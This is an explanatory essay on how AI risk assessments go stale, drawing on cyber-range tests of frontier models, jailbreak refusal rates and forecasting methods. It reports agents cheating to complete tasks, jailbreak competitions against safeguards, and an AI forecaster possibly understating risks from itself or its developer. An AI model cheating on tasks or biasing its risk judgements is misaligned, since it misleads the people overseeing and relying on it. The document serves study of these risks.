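# Keeping AI risk assessments current at the pace of model releases

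## Why AI risk assessments go out of date

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, given stated models, safeguards and uses. AI companies write them about their own models, and government institutes, independent evaluators and expert panels also write them. Each assessment has a coverage date, up to which its writers claim to have considered evidence. Developers keep training models and changing safeguards after that date, but the published judgement does not change.

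Tests of hacking ability in 2026 show how quickly a risk assessment can go out of date. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was the first model to take over "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that would take humans an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and the test did not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

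On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

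The test conditions limit what follows from this. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets them out:

- The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the Windows domains. Their one goal was to recover the password hash of the research domain's administrator account.
- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Automated endpoint protection was running, but no human or AI team was responding to incidents.
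- AISI had turned off one family of Windows protections, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines' security patches dated from before September 2026.
- A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual today. Even so, the April judgement was no longer a reliable guide by December. The December result is evidence about capability under favourable conditions, and it doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed against a company with a staffed security team.

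A judgement about a model can also go out of date while the model stays the same. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's December report covers the same model. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the targets differed and Zero Energy had the gaps just listed. But by December, someone relying only on the September conclusion would have underestimated the risk.

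### What an assessment rests on

An AI risk assessment depends on five things: the model's capability (what it can do), its behaviour (what it tends to do), the safeguards around it, who has access to it, and the threat (who or what might cause harm, and what defences exist against it). A public release can change all five at once, but each can also change without a new release.

AI capabilities advance inside companies before they advance in public releases. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, yet about a month after its launch AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint beat one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The first version had never beaten Cooling Tower. A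 model's score can also rise without any change to its weights. In April AISI found that results were still improving at the largest computing budget it tried, so a larger budget would probably have raised the same model's score.

Companies sometimes disclose such changes early. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Outsiders learned of this possibility before the release only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

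Models in the same family can behave quite differently, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the next. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, two models dated six days apart. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.8%. Bad behaviour can also do damage before launch, once a company's own staff start using a model. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block GPT-6 Astra from internal use.

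Safeguards can improve or weaken after an assessment. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.) An assessment of the older model would have understated the newer one's protection on that measure. Safeguards weaken because attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks after the assessors have finished. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions to collect jailbreaks since September 2024. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which catches old vulnerabilities that return but not methods that nobody had thought of at the coverage date.

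Access is the easiest part of a risk assessment to overlook, because it can change while every test score stays the same. A company may admit more customers, thieves may copy the model, or a competitor may release a comparable one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they were right, an assessment that relied on Anthropic's restrictions was already incomplete, since restricting one model does less good when a comparable one is available elsewhere. Anthropic followed Preview with Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, two months after the first announcement, and anyone relying on the old access terms had to check the new ones.

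The threat depends partly on how much an attack costs. The median successful run against Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Constantin puts the fastest run at about $50. Many more people could afford to try at those prices than could hire a skilled human team for the same work. Defenders can reduce the threat by patching and monitoring their systems. After the December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their own risk assessments, which depend on assessments of the models and go out of date when those do.

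### The pace of releases

Gray Swan's tracker held 78 model reports at the start of December 2026. Five cover models dated from 10 to 18 November: three versions of Gemini 4 and two of GPT-6.2.

METR, an independent evaluator best known for measuring time horizons, gives a slower count. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can run unattended. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added between 4 February and 8 May 2026. The log undercounts new models, because METR lists three other recent ones that it had not measured, including GPT-5.5, and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record. At the rate in the log, a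 twice-yearly assessment would have to cover about a dozen new models each time.

### Latency, manipulation resistance and expert burden

Any method for keeping judgements current has costs, and three criteria make the methods comparable.

Latency is the time between an event that should change a risk judgement and the publication of the revised judgement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and METR published a time horizon for it on 8 May, a latency of 31 days. AISI finished testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended and about two weeks after launch. The choice of starting event matters a lot, because counting from launch understates latency if the company had already been using the model internally for months.

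Manipulation resistance is how hard it is for an interested party to move the published judgement away from what the evidence supports. Experimenters can measure it by trying to shift the judgement, then recording how much money or effort a given shift takes and how long it lasts. Where an assessment depends on a company's cooperation, a cruder indicator is the share of the evidence that the company controls. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Redaction isn't manipulation, and the stated reason is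 sensible, but outsiders can't check the conclusion against the redacted evidence, which makes any manipulation harder for them to notice.

Expert burden covers how much skilled time a method needs for each update and whether people will keep giving it. The natural measures are hours per update, updates per year, and the fraction of contributors still answering after several rounds. Automated evaluations still take skilled time. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model it evaluates, which in theory should take about a day. It takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. Harder tests take even more time. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work before any model had been tested.

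### The arithmetic of periodic reports

The simplest way to stay current is to publish a new assessment on a schedule, as Anthropic does with its risk reports. Let T be the number of days from one coverage date to the next, and L the number of days from a coverage date to publication. Suppose something important happens t days after a coverage date, too late for that report. The next coverage date is T − t days away, and the next report appears L days after that:

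$$\text{latency} = (T - t) + L$$

If the event is equally likely to fall on any day, t averages T/2, so latency averages L + T/2. If the event falls just after a coverage date, latency is almost L + T. For a report that comes out every 180 days and takes 30 days to write up and publish, the average latency is 30 + 90 = 120 days, and the worst case is 30 + 180 = 210 days.

By the same numbers, the evidence in the latest report is 30 days old on the day of publication and 210 days old just before the next report replaces it.

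Cutting a day from the write-up time L reduces average latency by a full day, twice as much as cutting a day from the interval T between reports. But L is only 30 days, so there isn't much left to cut. Halving T to 90 days lowers the average latency to 75 days and the worst case to 120, but it roughly doubles the experts' workload if each report takes as much work as before.

The assumption of random timing is generous, because companies choose their launch dates. A company that also writes its own assessments may launch a model just after a coverage date, by design or by accident, which leaves the longest wait until an assessment covers that model.

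Interim notes between reports shorten the wait. If an organisation covers half of the important events in an interim note within 14 days and the rest in its regular reports, the average wait falls from 120 days to 67. The longest wait is still 210 days, for events the interim notes miss.

METR's time horizons give a rough sense of how much AI capabilities can change in 120 or 210 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts their doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, they grow by a factor of about 2.1 over 120 days and 3.8 over 210. Earlier estimates were slower, with METR (2026) giving a doubling time of around 7 months for 2019 to 2025. For cyber capabilities, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated a doubling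 time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 120 days | Growth over 210 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Cyber, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
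| Software, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.1 times | 3.8 times |

In November 2025, cyber capability was estimated to double every 8 months, so someone who chose a six-month reporting interval would have expected it to less than double between reports, even in the worst case. Three months later, the expected growth over six months was close to threefold, so the reporting schedule was also out of date.

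These factors describe capability and don't convert into risk. A doubled time horizon doesn't double the chance or severity of a harm, because the measure leaves out safeguards, access and defences. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, growth over 210 days lies between about 3.3 and 4.4 times. The horizons themselves are much less robust, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for judging how fast an assessment ages, which depends on the doubling time.

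Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, so recent doublings of AI time horizons are more comparable with one another than with early ones.

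Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR concedes part of the objection, acknowledging that its tasks are well specified and automatically scored and that agents do worse on messier work. How much this matters depends on the risk. Breaking into a network to recover a password hash has a checkable goal, so METR's trend is probably a fair guide to that risk. The trend may well overstate the change for harms that require months of coordination among people.

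Quick revisions can also be noisy. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the software forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In November, Kinniment and colleagues used a new and harder set of tasks and estimated the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, close to the January forecast. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it isn't clear that an assessor who discarded the January forecast in March would have been better off.

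### Four ways to update between reports

A living forecast is a probability or estimate that forecasters revise whenever new evidence arrives. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so others can read the price as a probability. A standing panel is a fixed group of experts who answer questions repeatedly over months or years, more often than periodic reviews such as the International AI Safety Report are published. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires someone to reassess when it is met, such as a new model passing a test that its predecessors failed. These methods can be combined. For example, a jump in a market price could be the trigger for sending a question to a panel.

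## Forecasts that are continuously revised

A living forecast begins with a question that someone can settle later. Forecasters answer it with probabilities and update them as they learn more. A platform combines their answers into one figure, which anyone can look up on any day. Once the outcome is clear, an official resolves the question and the platform scores the forecasters.

### Writing, resolving and scoring a question

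Many questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, ask whether an event will happen by a given date. Moderators review each proposed question and help edit it, aiming for terms that readers could agree on both before and after the event. Metaculus considers "When will the United States collapse?" too vague and prefers a question about the country's score in a named freedom index for 2050.

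AI risks are hard to turn into forecasting questions. Nobody could settle "How dangerous is GPT-6.2 Astra?", so the question writer has to pick something observable, such as "Will AISI report before 1 July 2027 that a model has taken over a test network defended by humans?" The answer would bear on the risk of real attacks, but it also depends on whether AISI builds such a network and publishes the result in time. A forecast of 20% could mean that forecasters doubt the models' ability or that they doubt AISI will report by the deadline.

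Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question. Besides Yes and No, they can resolve it as Ambiguous if it's unclear what happened, or Annulled if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Nobody receives a score in either of these cases. Question writers often assume, without saying so, that a data source won't change its methods, which is risky in AI. METR moved to a harder set of tasks in 2026, so a question about "METR's longest time horizon" would have needed a rule for which tasks counted. For its most important questions, Metaculus can name in advance a person or group, called a Resolution Council, whose judgement settles the answer.

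Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that occurred receives

$$\text{score} = 100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform averages a forecaster's scores over the lifetime of a question, so updating slowly lowers the score. A forecast of 50% scores 0 points, 80% on the right answer scores 68, and 20% on the right answer scores -132. Suppose a 100-day question resolves Yes, and evidence on day 40 justified moving from 50% to 80%. A forecaster who waits until day 70 to move scores about 20 points less than one who moves on day 40. Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. Spot scores are useful for comparing forecasters, but they give forecasters no reason to keep updating after that moment.

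### Updating without counting evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision that new evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% risk has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If D means that the danger is real and E is the new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\text{not }D\mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)} \times \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid \text{not }D)}$$

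The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose the odds that the danger is real are 1:19, a probability of 5%, and a test result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3:19, and the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14%.

Suppose two more results arrive, and each on its own would also be three times as likely if the danger were real. A forecaster who treats all three results as independent multiplies the odds by 3 three times, which raises them to 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%.

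That is right only if the results really are independent, given whether or not the danger is real. If the tests share tasks, or the models are close relatives, anyone who has seen one result could have largely predicted the others. The correct multiplier for a second result takes the first as already known:

$$\frac{P(E_2\mid D, E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }D, E_1)}$$

If this ratio is 1.2 for each of the two later results, the final probability is about 19%. If the later results only repeat the first, it stays at 14%. The three reports could therefore justify a probability anywhere from 14% to 59%, depending on how much they overlap.

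Frequent AI releases make this kind of double counting easy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat AISI's Zero Energy network, but the models are related and attacked the same network with the same router misconfiguration. Forecasters estimating the chance that AI can break into hardened company networks should raise their estimate a lot for one result and only a little more for the other. News stories about the test, and a developer's risk rating that cites it, should add almost nothing. Each of these has its own date and headline, though, and a forecaster who raises the estimate every time will overshoot.

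A forecast may also need revising when nothing has happened. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance of occurring within a year, at a steady rate. After six months without one, the chance of one in the remaining six is about 16%. A forecaster who still gives 30% for that year is overestimating the risk.

### Combining forecasts and discounting old ones

Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. It uses only the latest forecast from each person. If n numbers those forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest, the weights follow

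$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

The platform's weighted median is the probability at which the weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half of their total. With ten forecasters, the newest forecast has 8.7 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest three have just over half of the total weight. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 have about half. A median is harder to distort than an average, because a single forecast of 99% moves it no more than a forecast just above the middle would.

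These weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If 100 people answer a question in January and nobody forecasts again, the figure shown in June is still the one from January, however many models have come out since. One remedy is to estimate when forecasters last changed their views as a group and give most of the weight to later forecasts, but this doesn't help if nobody has come back to update.

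Metaculus lets forecasters withdraw a forecast, so that it stops counting from then on, or reaffirm it, which records the same number with a new date. A withdrawal can move the Community Prediction even if nobody has changed their mind about the event. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. Anyone using a change in the Community Prediction as a warning sign should check whether people revised their forecasts or the group of forecasters changed.

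### Whether frequent updates go with accuracy

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 people who forecast on 481 questions and could update their forecasts whenever they liked. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − p)², where p is again the probability on the outcome that occurred. A perfect score is 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. To make the test fair, they measured people's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half.

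People who made small, frequent updates were more accurate than people who made large, infrequent ones, with average Brier scores of 0.29 and 0.43 respectively. Small updaters were already more accurate on their initial forecasts, while frequent updaters started no better than anyone else and gained their advantage as the questions went on. Frequency therefore seems to be the habit that matters for keeping a forecast current. Some of the advantage may come from reading more, since frequent updaters also logged in more often and clicked on more news links.

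The good forecasters made small changes because their earlier forecasts were already close, so their example is not a reason to make small updates deliberately. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank everyone's updates by up to 30% in a simulation, the final forecasts got as much as 4% worse. Enlarging the updates by 20 to 30% made the final forecasts about 0.3% better.

I'm less sure how far the benefit of frequency extends to AI.

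The average person in the tournament made only two forecasts per question, so the comparison is mostly between updating occasionally and hardly updating at all. Atanasov and colleagues also looked at 175 superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of a season. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and among them the link between updating frequency and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant. The researchers add that their results may not apply to fields where evidence arrives in a few large steps, such as clinical trials. Evidence about AI often arrives that way. For example, anyone who had expected Zero Energy to hold for another year should have revised their forecast substantially on 1 December.

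### Models that forecasters rerun when data arrive

Some forecasters put part of their reasoning into equations, so that they can change an input and run the calculation again. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does this to forecast when AI will reach several levels of capability. One level is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Many risk judgements depend on these dates, although they are forecasts of capability, not harm.

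The group's model originally relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives in August: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

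$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date of about May 2028. The answer is sensitive to the inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. With a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, it is 2030.

The authors then adjust the full model's output by judgement, so two people can run the same model on the same data and publish different forecasts. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

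These forecasts have moved a long way in a year. In April, three months after the AI Futures Project published its forecasting model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from new METR data, including a result for Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1 year, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. Opus 4.6 therefore affected the forecast through more than one input. That can be legitimate if the inputs reflect different facts about Opus 4.6, but a reviewer should check for double counting.

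In August the dates moved only slightly. Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar answers. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same person guessed the parameters for all three. The group acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simplified model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

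The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

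Updating the model meant keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. This works like Bayes' rule, discarding possibilities that the evidence makes implausible. When the evidence was given less than a 4% chance beforehand, few simulations remain, and the new forecast depends heavily on that one piece of evidence. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

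The group also checks its scenario against events, and the results have shifted too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The August estimate was 70 to 90%. In November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The measures differ, so this isn't a simple reversal, but a reader who saw only the August estimate would have come away with a very different impression.

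### Modelling a training delay within a day

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model. Since August, the AI Futures Project's main forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a voluntary delay doesn't change them automatically, and someone has to model it separately.

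Lifland (2026) did so a day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The model's median estimate was that a six-week delay in pretraining, the main stage of training, would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei had also proposed a waiting period before companies use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic would try 14 days, and Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90. On 2 December, Gould and Bostock (2026) published their own results from the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They explain that the waits have limited effect because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly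 behind the new one.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

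Two analyses within two days is very fast, and it was possible because the model already existed and outsiders could use it. Their similar results are not independent confirmation, since any error in the model affects both. The results also can't be checked against events, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened if Anthropic hadn't delayed.

### How well AI systems forecast

To keep a forecast current, people have to notice new evidence, read it and revise their numbers. AI systems can now do much of this work. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The best of these systems now perform about as well as skilled humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

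The clearest evidence comes from FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each round. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
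| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the Pros were better, but it doesn't establish equality either. Under a normal approximation, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6.5 to +6, which is consistent with a moderate advantage for either side but not with one as large as the 2025 gaps. Four of the ten Pros still finished above every bot.

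The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, also notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in late August, including first. This was quick progress, given that in a February survey by the institute's expert panel, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

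Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises several objections to the benchmark. The human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems answer different questions, so comparing them with that baseline depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. Developers also get repeated attempts, so one system may eventually pass the baseline by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the dispute, but its objections are reasonable. They are weaker against FutureEval, where bots and Pros compete head to head, and FutureEval's results make the parity finding more believable.

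### Whether AI can take over routine updating

The strongest argument for having AI forecasters make routine updates is that they would be cheaper and faster than people. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of human superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster could reconsider hundreds of questions after every model release. People would still write the questions, settle disputed resolutions and review large changes to the forecasts.

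AI risk questions differ from the questions these systems have been shown to answer well. Many risk questions are conditional, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the chance of a serious attack. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

Others concern rare disasters, where scores take a very long time to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one system gives every disaster question a probability of 1% and another gives 0.1%, a tenfold difference in estimated risk. Under Metaculus's rule, the second system scores 1.3 points more each time nothing happens and 332 points less if a disaster occurs. More than 250 uneventful questions would offset one disaster, so even a long record might not show which system was right.

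Adding more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily help. In the summer FutureEval round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. Bots that run on the same few frontier models may also share mistakes. If they do, a forecaster who counts their agreement as independent evidence repeats the double-counting error.

An AI forecaster may also have to judge the risk from itself, a closely related model or its developer's other products. Its developer could train it, deliberately or not, to give reassuring answers about the company's models. A model with goals that its developer didn't intend might also understate the danger to further those goals. Accuracy on elections or share prices wouldn't rule out either problem, because a system can forecast those honestly and still be biased about AI. The bias would be hardest to detect on questions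 that never resolve, because those forecasts can't be scored.

An assessor can check for bias with little effort by putting the same question to models from competing developers, or by describing the same test results under different company names and seeing whether the probability changes. Neither check would catch a bias that all of the models share, so people should make the final judgement on questions about the danger of AI systems, even where an AI does the routine updating. Metaculus already separates human and AI forecasts to some extent by excluding bots from its aggregates by default.

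### Latency, manipulation and abandoned forecasts

Forecasters can revise a living forecast within minutes of new evidence, but only if they are paying attention. The AI Futures Project took one day to respond to Anthropic's delay and five to respond to METR's November report. Its second-quarter update appeared in mid-August, 136 days after the previous one, partly because the authors were finishing other publications. The project responded quickly to dramatic news but let its scheduled review slip, so evidence that builds up slowly, without a single alarming headline, is the most likely to go unexamined.

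Human attention is scarce on public platforms too, so Metaculus tries to approve only as many questions as its forecasters can properly consider. A platform could help readers spot neglected questions by showing, next to each probability, the age of the forecasts that carry most of the weight in it. An AI forecaster that reconsiders every question weekly would also help, as long as readers can see which updates came from people.

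Recency weighting keeps a forecast current but also makes it easier to manipulate. If a question has 100 standing forecasts and 14 new accounts all enter the same extreme probability, those accounts hold more than half of the weight under the formula above, and the Community Prediction moves to their number. With an unweighted median, they would need more than 100 accounts. Moderators might well notice, and forecasters who updated in response would pull the figure back, but on a neglected question nobody may update for weeks. Scores are a weak deterrent because a manipulator with disposable accounts has no reputation to protect.

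A model-based forecast depends on few authors and few sources of data, although it has no crowd of forecasters that someone could flood. Several of the November calculations used Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate, for which Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic could shift such a forecast just by choosing what to release. The authors also openly argue for a pause in AI research. Publishing the model is a partial defence, because critics can change the inputs and see how much the conclusion depends on them.

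Questions that never resolve are harder to fix. A conditional pair on Metaculus asks for the probability of an event if some condition holds and if it doesn't. Once the condition is settled, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition wasn't met, so nobody can score the comparison policymakers usually want. Forecasters can still build a record on related questions that do resolve, such as whether a model will beat a particular test network by a given date. These questions should be chosen before anyone knows which answers will look reassuring.

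## Prediction markets on AI

A forecast on a public platform goes stale when nobody has a reason to revisit it. A prediction market gives people a financial reason, because anyone who spots an outdated price can profit by trading against it. The standard Yes contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When it costs 30 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, while someone who puts it at 20% would rather bet on No. Buying Yes raises the price and buying No lowers it, until few traders see a bet worth making. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) therefore treats the price as approximately a real-time consensus forecast.

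### How closely a price matches a probability

A market price can be a loose approximation of traders' average belief. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) mentions a challenge from the economist Charles Manski, who argued that a price only places the average belief within a wide interval. Suppose that all traders have the same budget, stake all of it and care only about expected profit. At a price of 10 cents, the bets balance when 10% of traders back Yes and 90% back No. If the Yes traders think the chance of the event is barely above 10% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average belief is about 1%. If the Yes traders are certain and everyone else thinks the chance is just under 10%, the average is about 19%. Under these assumptions, a price p is consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p².

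Manski's interval is a worst case, because few traders stake everything they have on one question. If traders have equal wealth and logarithmic utility, a common model of caution about money, the price equals their average belief exactly. But wealth is never equal, so richer traders' beliefs count for more, and a 10% price on an AI risk can't be assumed accurate to a percentage point.

### Hanson's scoring rule

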